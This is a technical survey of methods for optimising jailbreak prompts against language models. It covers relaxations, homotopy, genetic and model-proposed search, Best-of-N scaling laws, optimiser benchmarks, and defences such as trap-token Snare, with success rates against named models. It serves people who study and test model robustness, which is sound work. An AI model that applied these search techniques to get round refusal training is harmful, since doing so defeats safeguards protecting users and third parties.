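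ADC adjusts token weights directly rather than through softmax scores. With a softmax, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's weight, so a token that has lost almost all its weight can hardly regain it. ADC can restore a token it has removed.

Hu and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with fixed limits on 520 harmful requests.

| Tokens kept at each position | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
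|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

A large rounding gap would produce the zero for three tokens on Llama 2, but the team did not report the relaxed losses needed to confirm this. GCG succeeded on 53.8% of the same requests to Llama 2 with slightly more computation.

ADC did less well when the model had to produce an exact string. On Llama 2, it succeeded in 32.6% of cases, compared with 41.3% for GCG. A combined version that runs ADC first and then passes its best suffix to GCG reached 75.4%, using two-thirds of GCG's computation. Hu and colleagues explain that ADC slows once the loss is low. Substitution is better suited to that stage because it compares real prompts by their true loss.

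### Energy functions and noisy gradients

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, use a relaxation to find prompts that also read well. They keep a vector of scores for each position and minimise an energy, which is a weighted sum of costs:

E = λ₁ × (token-forcing loss) + λ₂ × (fluency cost) + λ₃ × (other costs)

The fluency term is low when the scores at each position match a language model's prediction of the next token. Other terms can reward closeness in meaning to the original request or the presence of certain words. The energy is a penalty, so it has the limits of weighted sums described earlier.

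Each step of the search adds random noise to the gradient step:

new scores = old scores − η∇E + noise

This is Langevin dynamics, a method for drawing samples in which low energies are more likely. On the function x⁴ − 2x² + x/2 from the first section, plain descent from x = 2 stops at the local minimum near 0.93, but noise can carry the search over the hump and into the deeper valley near −1.06. With small steps and suitably scaled noise, the long-run density of the points visited is proportional to e^(−E). The density at the bottom of the deeper valley is then about 2.7 times that at the bottom of the other. COLD-Attack starts with strong noise to explore widely and reduces it later.

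The method turns the scores into text only at the end. A language model guides the choice of tokens, because the text is usually not fluent otherwise. This step can raise the attack loss, since the decoder chooses tokens for fluency as well as closeness to the scores.

The COLD-Attack team tested several methods on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama 2 |
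|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with no attack | 30% | 26% | 4% | 4% |
| PEZ | 6% | 22% | 6% | 8% |
| GBDA | 8% | 12% | 18% | 8% |
| GCG | 92% | 84% | 42% | 68% |
| COLD-Attack | 86% | 84% | 90% | 66% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, adding a suffix from PEZ or GBDA did worse than sending the plain request. COLD-Attack roughly matched GCG on three models and took about a tenth of the time. Its prompts had perplexities of 25 to 33, compared with several hundred or more for GCG. Its large lead on Mistral is partly due to GCG's stopping rule, which ended the search as soon as a reply contained no stock refusal phrase, even if the reply was harmless.

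### Functional homotopy

Relaxations make the prompt continuous. Wang and colleagues leave the prompt as tokens and change the model instead, whose weights are already continuous. They write the loss as F(p, x), where p stands for the weights and x for the prompt, and use a homotopy, a gradual transformation of an easy problem into a hard one. Wang and colleagues call their version functional homotopy. It has three stages:

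1. Keep the starting suffix fixed and fine-tune the model by gradient descent until it complies, saving copies of the weights along the way.
2. Take a saved copy slightly closer to the original model and search for a suffix that works on it, starting from the last one that worked.
3. Repeat until the suffix works on the original model.

The loss changes only slightly between neighbouring copies, so a suffix that works on one is probably close to a suffix that works on the next. Suppose an attack on the toy model needs a loss below 0.5, and fine-tuning changes the losses of three prompts as follows, while all other prompts stay above 0.5.

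| Prompt | Weakened model | Intermediate model | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| ab | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| bb | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

A greedy search on the original model can't leave aa. With the homotopy, aa works on the weakened model. On the intermediate model, the search moves to ab and stops there, since the loss is low enough. On the original model, ab has a high loss, but bb is one substitution away, so the search can get past the barrier. The numbers are chosen to make this work, and such a path isn't guaranteed in general. Wang and colleagues' own hardness theorem implies that no method of this kind can always succeed quickly unless P equals NP.

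The team used random substitutions in the searches, so plain random search is the natural control. The table gives success rates on 200 requests after 500 and 1,000 steps.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, 500 | Llama 3 8B, 1,000 | Llama 2 7B, 500 | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (evolves handwritten prompts) | 17.0% | 19.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Random substitutions | 33.5% | 47.0% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
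| GCG | 44.5% | 59.0% | 53.5% | 63.5% |
| Functional homotopy | 46.0% | 76.5% | 86.5% | 99.5% |

On Llama 2, the chain of models raised the success rate of random substitution from 37.5% to 99.5%. This increase is better evidence that poor starting points hold back greedy search than the small gains, described earlier, from accepting worse candidates. However, the step counts exclude the fine-tuning, which the other methods don't need. Fine-tuning once for the whole test set and skipping many of the saved copies reduced this overhead.

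Fine-tuning also had a version of the token-forcing problem. A model trained only on the target openings often learned to repeat the opening and add nothing, which the judge rejected. Training on 8,000 harmful conversations helped, but the copies closest to the original model remained the hardest to attack.

The method requires the ability to fine-tune the model's weights. Someone who can do this and only wants harmful replies can stop after the first stage, since the weakened model already complies. The later stages are useful to a tester who wants to know whether any prompt breaks the unmodified model, or to an attacker who hopes to use the suffix elsewhere.

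### Why success with embeddings does not imply a text prompt

Real prompts correspond to only a tiny fraction of all possible embedding sequences, so the lowest loss over all embeddings is a lower bound on the lowest loss over text. If this global minimum were high, no text prompt could succeed. A low minimum does not show that a successful prompt exists, because the point that reaches it may have no good prompt nearby.

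*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which altered embeddings made models answer harmful requests, but rounding them to tokens returned each original request word for word.

Embedding solutions can also fail when their use changes slightly. Wen and colleagues optimised soft prompts to match pictures under CLIP, then gave them to an image generator that uses the same text encoder. On one set of pictures, images generated from the soft prompts had a similarity score of 0.41, compared with 0.70 for images generated from the real-token prompts that PEZ found.

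Failing to round a relaxed solution to a working text prompt does not show that no such prompt exists, since one may lie far from that solution. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, searched directly over real tokens, with no request in the prompt. Random single-token substitutions found nonsense sequences that often led to the harmful reply, although the method needed longer sequences and many more queries than ordinary suffix attacks. Their result fits Salvatore and colleagues' conjecture that many nonsense sequences make a given continuation likely.

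An embedding attack is a threat to models with published weights, because anyone who runs such a model can feed it vectors directly. When users can send only text, a tester has to find a working text prompt before counting the attack as a jailbreak.

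## Search by sampling, mutation and learned proposals

A black-box searcher cannot compute gradients, but it can compare prompts using a single number for each, either the loss or a judge's score for the reply. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the next prompt, which determines which prompts count as neighbours and where a search can get stuck.

### Random substitution

The simplest method replaces one randomly chosen token with another and keeps the change if the loss falls. Each prompt has the same neighbours as in greedy substitution, so the local minima are also the same. In the toy table with nine prompts, this search can never leave aa.

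Changing two tokens at once lets the search escape from aa. Four prompts differ from aa in both tokens, and two of them, bb and cc, have a lower loss, so a random double change improves the prompt half the time. But a 20-token suffix for Llama 2 has about 195 billion neighbours that differ in two tokens, roughly 300,000 times as many as differ in one. A few hundred random samples will miss those with a lower loss unless they are common.

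Random substitution also needs a score that responds to small changes. If the model refuses every neighbouring prompt, a judge scores them all about the same, and the search has little basis for choosing among them. Token probabilities help because the loss can fall long before the reply changes. A gradient-free search that used them did about as well as GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's compute-matched ranking, which the next section describes.

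### Genetic search

A genetic search keeps a population of prompts. In each round, it scores them all, discards the worst and makes new ones from the rest. Mutation changes part of one prompt at random, while crossover joins part of one prompt to part of another. Because of crossover, the prompts that can be reached from a given prompt in one step depend on what else is in the population.

Suppose the loss of a four-token prompt is the sum of the toy table's values for its first pair of tokens and its last pair. The prompts bbaa and aabb each have a loss of 1.2, and no single-token substitution improves either. Joining the first half of bbaa to the second half of aabb gives bbbb, the global minimum, with a loss of 0.4. Crossover changed two tokens at once by copying a good pair from another prompt in the population.

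The cut has to fall between groups of interdependent tokens. Cutting both prompts after the first token gives babb and abaa, with losses of 2.2 and 3.0. In ordinary text, the end of a sentence is usually a better place to cut than the middle.

*VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticises genetic jailbreak searches for relying on their starting population. Two well-known methods start from handwritten prompts, many of which already work on the target model. Their success rates therefore partly measure the quality of those prompts, and the methods tend to find weaknesses that developers already know about. For a fairer comparison, Lochab and colleagues also ran both methods without the starting prompts that already worked.

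### Language models that propose prompts

A language model can also act as the proposing model, which writes a new prompt in each round after reading the goal and a record of earlier prompts, replies and scores. The target model replies, a judge scores the reply, and the software adds the result to the record. In this search, the neighbours are the prompts that the proposing model is likely to write next, given that record.

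A proposing model can make very large changes to a prompt in one step. For example, it can replace "in French" with "auf Deutsch" without passing through a mixture of the two languages. It can also reword a whole request while keeping its meaning, which random substitution would almost never do. The target's replies give the proposing model more information than a score does, since a reply may show that the target misunderstood the question.

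Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that such a search can find only prompts that the proposing model would write. It is therefore unlikely to find the garbled "evil twins" described earlier, even though some of them work. The proposing model's capability also matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that more capable models were better attackers. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

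*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compared how attack success grows with computation for optimisation, self-refinement, sampling and genetic search. Methods that work on whole prompts used computation more efficiently than those focused on optimisation. The study describes success as rising quickly with computation and then levelling off.

### Searching for a distribution of prompts

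A language model that writes prompts defines a probability distribution over them, so a searcher can look for the best distribution instead of the best prompt. Let p(x) be the probability that an ordinary language model writes the prompt x, and r(x) the reward for x, such as its average judge score. If the only aim is to maximise expected reward, an optimal distribution can put all its probability on the best prompt.

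Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They discuss it as a problem in fine-tuning language models, where developers prevent it by penalising distance from the original model. The same objective works for prompts:

maximise E[r(x)] − β D(q, p), with x drawn from q

Here q is the distribution the searcher chooses, β is a positive weight, and D(q, p) = E[log q(x) − log p(x)] is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To solve the problem, define

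q\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all prompts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β[log q\*(x) − log p(x) + log Z]. When we substitute this into the objective, the terms in log p(x) cancel:

E[r(x)] − β D(q, p) = β log Z − β D(q, q\*)

Z doesn't depend on q. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is q = q\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for sequences of actions by AI agents, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

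The table shows q\* for three prompts to the toy model that avoids tea.

| Prompt | p | Reward | q\*, β = 1 | q\*, β = 0.1 | q\*, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fluent but fails | 0.90 | 0 | 78% | 0.1% | 0% |
| B, fluent and works | 0.09 | 0.9 | 19% | 76.7% | 0.04% |
| C, garbled and works | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2% | 23.2% | 99.96% |

When β is large, q\* stays close to the ordinary language model. At β = 0.1, it favours B, which is both fluent and effective. At β = 0.01, it puts almost all its probability on C, which has a slightly higher reward.

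Fluency enters through p. The logarithm of q\*(x) is log p(x) + r(x)/β − log Z, so the most probable prompt under q\* is the one that minimises

−r(x) + β × (−log p(x))

This is the penalty form from the section on constraints, with β as the weight and −log p(x) as the fluency cost. Unlike perplexity, this cost is not averaged over tokens, so it also favours short prompts.

Each local minimum of the penalised loss is a mode of q\*, a prompt more probable than all its neighbours. A single greedy search ends at one mode, whereas a set of samples from q\* can include many. A region's total probability determines how often it is sampled, so a region with many fairly good prompts can be sampled more often than one with a single excellent prompt.

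Even with a known formula, q\* is hard to sample from. Computing Z directly requires summing over every possible prompt. If rewards are at most 1, rejection sampling avoids this sum by drawing prompts from p and keeping each with probability exp((r(x) − 1)/β). At β = 0.1 in the table, it keeps about 4% of the draws. If p produced a working prompt only once in a million draws and β were small, rejection sampling would need around a million draws or more for each prompt it kept.

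### Amortised search

Amortised search does most of the computation in advance. The searcher trains or reuses a model that generates promising prompts directly, so each new candidate takes little computation.

Lochab and colleagues fine-tune a small language model for each harmful request. In their objective, p is the small model before fine-tuning, β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply. The ideal distribution over prompts x is then proportional to p(x) × P(harmful reply | x), so by Bayes' rule it is the distribution of prompts given a harmful reply. In practice, they substitute a judge's score for the log-probability. They estimate the gradient with REINFORCE and use it to update the small model's weights rather than the prompt, so they need only the target's replies.

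The objective rewards variety because −log q(x) is large for prompts the small model rarely writes. In tests on 50 requests to Vicuna 7B, the model's prompts shared less wording with one another than prompts from the two genetic methods did. But prompts with different wording can exploit the same weakness. The objective also doesn't guarantee that the model finds every mode. If q\* consists of two equally probable groups of prompts, a model that covers only one has a divergence D(q, q\*) of log 2, or about 0.69. Training may never reduce this divergence, because all the model's samples come from the group it already covers. The reverse divergence, D(q\*, q), would be infinite, but estimating it requires samples from q\*.

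*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* avoids training on attacks altogether. Instead of writing from left to right, a diffusion language model starts with a masked or noisy text and fills in all its positions over several steps, so it can also work backwards from a reply to a prompt. The searcher fixes the desired reply and lets the model fill in the prompt, restoring the reply after every step. This approximately samples from

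p(x | y) = p(x) P(y | x) / p(y)

which is q\* again, with β = 1 and log P(y | x) as the reward. The probabilities are those of the diffusion model, not the target, so the searcher still has to test the prompts on the target. If a fraction α of them work, the chance that at least one of N works is 1 − (1 − α)^N. With α = 0.02, 100 samples give an 87% chance.

The paper explains why α might be large enough by assuming that the diffusion model and the target both stay close to a shared reference distribution, such as their training data. This assumption is doubtful for a target with refusal training, because that training is meant to change how it answers harmful requests. The paper responds that the two models need to agree only on prompts that still work. This makes the argument more plausible but leaves open how many such prompts the diffusion model will produce, which only testing can show.

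In tests on three versions of Llama 3 8B with additional safety training, the method succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests, compared with 1% to 20% for GCG. The prompts had not been optimised against any of these models.

*SALSA* (Rajput et al., 2026) learns a distribution of suffixes from earlier attacks. It trains a variational autoencoder on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found for three small open models. The network's encoder compresses a suffix into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list back into text. After training, the decoder produces new suffixes from random numbers, without seeing the request.

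They also prove a bound on the average of J(s), the share of requests on which the suffix s works. The average over the generated suffixes differs from the average over the training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of suffixes. If the training suffixes work on 20% of requests on average and the distance is 0.05, the generated ones work on between 15% and 25%.

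The bound is of little use for new suffixes, because the training distribution gives probability only to the 1,686 suffixes in the collection. If 90% of the generated suffixes are new, the distance is at least 0.9, and the bound allows almost any success rate. It guarantees good results only for a generator that mostly copies its training data, so the evidence for SALSA has to come from experiments.

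On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which was not used to find the training suffixes, attacks succeeded 5% of the time with one generated suffix per request, 48% with 15 and 96% with 100. Generation took 0.04 seconds per prompt, compared with 367 seconds for GCG. These figures exclude the time GCG took to find the training suffixes and the time needed to run the target on up to 100 candidates and judge the replies. About three-quarters of the training suffixes came from a single model, and Rajput and colleagues expect to need new data as safety training changes.

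### Why variety helps

A search that always returns prompts of the same kind is a poor test of a model with many weaknesses. Suppose a tester has ten prompts, each with a 20% chance of working on a new model. The chance that at least one works is 89% if they succeed independently, but only 20% if they are near-copies that succeed or fail together.

Variety also helps developers repair a model. Training the model to refuse one kind of prompt may leave it vulnerable to others, and a search that keeps finding the same kind will not reveal them. This benefit depends on several kinds of prompt being effective. If only one kind works, sampling other kinds is wasted effort.

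### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* uses the simplest sampling method. It makes random changes to the surface form of a request, samples a reply to each version and stops when a judge flags a reply as harmful. Every attempt is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the search has no current prompt and cannot get stuck at a local minimum, but it also does not learn from earlier attempts.

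If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For a set of requests with different values of p,

success after N tries = 1 − average of (1 − p)^N

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, where p is 0.1 for half the requests and 0.001 for the other half. After 100 tries, nearly all of the first group have succeeded but only 9.5% of the second, so the overall rate is 55%. Using the average p of 0.0505 for every request would predict 99%. Using the average never underestimates the overall rate, because the probability that all N tries fail, (1 − p)^N, is convex in p, so its average is at least its value at the average p.

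SALSA's results show signs of the same effect. If every request had the same p, a success rate of 73% after 25 suffixes would imply p = 5.1%, while 96% after 100 would imply only 3.2%. The implied p falls because the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones. With only 100 requests, though, these estimates are noisy.

Averaging can also change which attack looks stronger. Suppose attack A has a 50% chance of success per try on a fifth of requests and never works on the rest, while attack B has a 5% chance per try on all of them. With one try, A succeeds on 10% of requests on average and B on 5%. After 15 tries, A has levelled off at 20% and B has reached 54%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, also after 15 tries.

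### The power law

In experiments on models from 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found that the success rate approximately followed

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

with a and b fitted to each model. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the failure rate, so failure falls as a power of N. Curves fitted to 1,000 samples predicted the success rate at up to 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, although they consistently underestimated it for the models with the highest final rates. When the researchers submitted a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time, so many successes depended partly on chance in the reply.

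The power law is surprising because failure on any one request falls exponentially with N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the mixture of easy and hard requests. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average of (1 − p)^N is 1/(N + 1), which is close to a power law with exponent 1. More generally, the exponent is b when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). Llama 3 8B had no comparable group of very hard requests, since the attack eventually succeeded on every request, and the attack's failure rate fell faster than a power law.

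Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution. Beta distributions cover the range from 0 to 1, and many have the required shape near zero. From 100 samples per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 samples with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent is not fixed. He adapts a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier. In his version, an attempt succeeds with probability

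p = min(1, exp(−a − h/T))

Here a is a barrier that belongs to the request, h is a second barrier drawn at random for each altered version of the request, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. With a = 2, h = 1 and T = 1, the probability is about 5%. These are barriers to a harmful reply from a given prompt, not the regions of high loss that separate prompts in a search.

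Averaging over the altered versions gives each request a mean success probability of exp(−E), where E is the request's effective barrier. In the trap model, E is approximately normally distributed across requests. Extremely hard requests are then too rare to produce a power law, so the failure rate falls faster than a power law, with an exponent that rises slowly with the logarithm of N. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Biroli's formula and fitted values give an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 samples, 1.0 at 1,000 and 1.5 at 10,000.

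Biroli fitted the trap model's five parameters to results from up to 100 altered versions of each request, then tested its predictions on a separate run with 10,000. On two Qwen models, the predicted failure rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution. The trap model also did better with labels from a stricter judge, and a fit at one temperature predicted success at four others. The trap model's advantage appears mainly at large N. On the smaller Qwen model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 samples.

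Researchers also disagree about how quickly the remaining failures disappear once nearly every request has succeeded. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that adding an optimised attack to the prompt can make the failure rate fall exponentially with the number of samples, rather than as a power law. They explain this by saying that the attack gives every request a minimum chance of success on each sample. If that minimum is 0.01, the failure rate must fall by at least 1% with each further sample.

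Biroli thinks the exponential phase in his own data comes from the limited number of test requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, which eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and failure on a single request falls exponentially. When he used larger subsets of his requests, the exponential phase began later, as this explanation predicts. But his experiments did not include the optimised attacks that Halder and colleagues used, so a strong attack may still create a real minimum.

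The trap model has other limits. Biroli tested it on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using at most 400 requests, all in English. Most of the experiments added noise to the embeddings, which requires white-box access, although a check with character-level changes gave similar results. On one Qwen model, people confirmed as harmful only 14% of the responses flagged by the main judge, compared with 79% for the stricter judge, so the fitted barriers do not measure rates of real harm. The trap model also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not describe GCG, genetic search or a proposing model that learns from earlier replies.

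## Comparing search methods, and what a failed search shows

Most of the success rates so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with a few older ones, and each paper uses its own models, budget and judge. In June 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif published a comparison of 14 optimisers under equal conditions. Each optimiser had to lower the token-forcing loss by changing a 20-token suffix. Each had 180 runs, covering every combination of four open models (Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B), 15 harmful requests and three random seeds. Every run had the same compute limit, roughly that of one GCG run of the original length.

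### Ranking the optimisers

For each run, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimisers from 1 (lowest loss) to 14, then averaged each optimiser's ranks. A gap of less than 1.48 between two averages could be due to chance.

| Optimiser | How it proposes substitutions | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | GCG with changes to how it samples candidates | about 3 |
| MAC | GCG with a gradient averaged over recent steps | about 3.5 |
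| GCG | token gradient | about 4.5 |
| RAL | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient | about 5 |

PAL was significantly better than GCG. MAC also did better than GCG, but that difference could be due to chance. HotFlip, which never checks the true loss of a swap, was significantly worse than every other method.

RAL matched GCG without computing any gradients, but gradients may still help. PAL, which uses them, is otherwise nearly the same search as RAL, and it leads RAL by about two ranks, more than chance would explain. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of gradients, because RAL also tests fewer candidates per step and can therefore take more steps for the same compute.

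GBDA and PEZ, the two relaxations in the comparison, ranked below most of the other methods. Both are older designs, and GBDA ran without a falling temperature. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not include projected gradient descent on the simplex or ADC, both of which did much better than the older relaxations in their developers' own tests. The best optimiser in *Claudini* also builds on a relaxation, so the low ranks are stronger evidence against GBDA and PEZ than against relaxation in general.

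The ranking of methods also depends on the compute budget. PAL came first and HotFlip last at every budget, but the full ranking at a thirtieth of the compute correlated only moderately with the final one (0.58). Methods that build a suffix one token after another did better at small budgets, because they reach a fairly low loss quickly and then stop.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also had a judge score the replies. The ranking of methods by loss and the ranking by jailbreak success had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Optimisers that reach a lower token-forcing loss therefore generally produce more jailbreaks. But the correlation is between averages for 14 methods, and an individual prompt with a lower loss can still be worse at jailbreaking than one with a higher loss, as with prompts A and B in the section on losses.

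### Changing the target or the loss

In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the optimiser fixed and changed one other part of the attack at a time. They ran each version on Gemma 3 12B and tested each resulting suffix on 100 requests not used in the search. Replacing the token-forcing loss with a margin loss, or adding terms based on the model's internal activity, did not consistently improve results. Replacing the standard target with one closer to what the model itself would write raised the median score by more than half.

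When the search optimised one suffix for ten requests at once, two of the changes to the loss also helped, raising the median by about half, while the better targets nearly tripled it.

This supports the suspicion that part of the gain Geisler and colleagues attributed to REINFORCE came from better targets. It is not conclusive, because the experiment did not include the REINFORCE objective and used only one model.

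### Three explanations of a failed search

A comparison of optimisers shows which search does best, but not whether a better one would have succeeded where they all failed. Suppose a tester runs an attack on a request and gets no harmful reply. There are three possible explanations:

- No prompt in the feasible set produces a harmful reply.
- Such a prompt exists, but the search missed it.
- The search minimised the wrong loss, so it found a prompt with a low loss and a harmless reply.

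In the toy table with nine prompts, a greedy search from aa fails both when bb would work and when no prompt would work because every loss is too high. The tester sees the same result in both cases.

One success by any method shows that a working prompt exists for that request. A failed search is much weaker evidence that none exists. If a search fails on all 100 requests in a test, its success rate on similar requests is probably below 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce 100 failures only about 5% of the time. This bound applies only to the search that was run. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry for image classifiers, where an attacker needs only one way through a defence but a defender must show that there is none.

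When one search method finds no jailbreaks, others may still find many. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) ran several attacks on a version of Llama 3 8B defended with circuit breakers. GCG succeeded on none of 100 requests, but Best-of-N sampling, which changes the request at random, succeeded on 59, and prompts proposed by a diffusion model succeeded on 92.

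Judge errors may have inflated the last two figures, especially for the diffusion attack, which used 1,024 prompts per request, so the judge had many chances to mislabel a harmless reply as harmful. But the REINFORCE objective also broke the same defence more often than a fixed target did, so much of GCG's failure probably came from its search and its loss.

### Search problems with a known answer

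A search can fail because it is weak or because the model is robust. One way to tell which is to test the search on problems with known solutions. Carlini and colleagues built such problems in 2023 by brute force, using GPT-2 and no harmful content. They put different token sequences in front of a short piece of text, such as the word "Barack", and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. They tried every sequence, or a million random ones if there were too many.

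After "Barack", the next token is almost always "Obama", but a few unusual contexts lead to something else, such as a closing bracket. Carlini and colleagues chose such rare outputs, which about one sequence in a million produced, and tested whether the attack could find any sequence that produced them. Brute force had already found one for each output, so a failure could only mean that the attack had missed it.

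They ran ARCA and GBDA on eight sets of problems that varied in output length and in the number of free tokens, which ranged from 2 to 20. They then made the task easier by allowing the attacks more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
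| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

A full GCG run evaluates 256,000 sequences. If one sequence in a million works, drawing that many at random would solve about 23% of the problems. ARCA and GBDA were therefore too weak to support any conclusion about a model they failed to break.

Carlini and colleagues ran the test only on GPT-2 because brute force takes a lot of computation. They argued that attacks which fail on such an easy model are unlikely to do better on a model with safety training. They treat passing as a minimum requirement. An attack that passes could still miss jailbreaks, which require longer and more specific replies than a single rare token.

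The published results of this test cover ARCA and GBDA, but the random-target task in *Claudini* serves as a similar test of later methods, including GCG and its variants. A suffix containing the target and an instruction to repeat it solves that task, but none of the published methods found a suffix with nearly as low a loss.

### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers who attacked image classifiers had already learned to distrust failed searches. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defences that make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent stops at once, even though a slightly larger change can still flip the label.

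Rounding produces missing or wrong gradients, called shattered gradients. Defences can also make the gradient random by altering the input differently each time, or make it vanish or explode by passing the input through a very deep computation.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that were accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 and were claimed to resist attackers with full access. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Against rounding, for example, an attacker can compute the output with the rounding in place but compute the gradient as if it were absent. PEZ uses the same approximation when it computes the gradient at a rounded prompt and applies it to the unrounded vector.

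They list five warning signs that a defence has hidden the adversarial examples rather than removed them:

- A single gradient step works better than many.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Attacks fail even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

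These signs need careful interpretation when the input is text. If black-box search beats gradient search on an image classifier, something is wrong with the gradient. But Wang and colleagues' ranking experiment suggested that a language model's gradient is only a rough guide even without any defence, and RAL matched GCG on ordinary models. An attack that fails with no limit on how much it can change the input is also a weaker sign for text. An attacker who can replace a whole picture must be able to change its label, but a language model could in principle refuse every prompt.

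Success by random sampling where gradients fail transfers better, because it shows directly that working prompts exist. The circuit-breaker results fit this pattern.

The absence of warning signs does not show that a defence is robust either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that the five signs, which researchers had begun to treat as a sufficient test, do not cover every case of gradient obfuscation.

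### Snare: planting local minima on purpose

Some recent defences set out to mislead the search. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, fine-tune a model so that suffix searches either get stuck in planted local minima or leave a recognisable mark. They choose 100 trap tokens that almost never occur in ordinary text. During training, they draw a random suffix S, replace one of its tokens with a trap token to get S′, and adjust the model to meet four conditions:

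- The token-forcing loss of S′ is lower than that of S by a margin.
- The token gradient ranks a trap token above every ordinary token.
- The loss of S′ stays above a floor, so the harmful reply remains unlikely.
- After S′, the model prefers a harmless reply that contains no refusal.

The first condition draws the search to the trap, and the third keeps the trap from working as an attack. In the toy table, aa already has both properties, because its loss is lower than its neighbours' but too high for a successful attack. Snare is meant to create many such prompts.

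S′ cannot satisfy both conditions if S has a loss below 2.42, because the margin is 0.42 and the floor is 2.0. Random suffixes may well have a loss at least that high, but a suffix that is close to working may not, so the training gives the defender the least control over the suffixes that matter most to an attacker.

The fourth condition targets attacks that stop as soon as a reply contains no refusal phrase. Against one such attack, AutoDAN, 96% to 100% of the apparent successes were harmless. An attacker who checked whether replies were harmful would not mistake these for successes.

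Du and colleagues tested five suffix attacks on three models, with 100 requests for each pairing, or 1,500 attempts in total. Without the defence, 53% succeeded. With it, 124 (8.27%) succeeded, and 109 of those (87.90%) could be traced because the prompt contained a trap token. Untraceable successes therefore fell from 53% of attempts to 1%.

Fine-tuning cut the success rate from 53% to about 8%, and tracing accounts for the rest of the drop to 1%. A traced attack still produces a harmful reply, which the user will see unless the operator checks for trap tokens before showing it.

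The tracing rate also depends heavily on one attack. Of the 109 traced jailbreaks, 91 came from an attack called Transfer, and Snare traced every jailbreak that Transfer produced. It traced 18 of the 33 jailbreaks (55%) from the other four attacks combined. A single trap token anywhere in the prompt counted as a trace. When Du and colleagues required trap tokens to make up more than 3% of the prompt, the tracing rate fell to 4%. The single-token rule flagged 0.23% of harmless inputs on two of the models and about 5% on the third.

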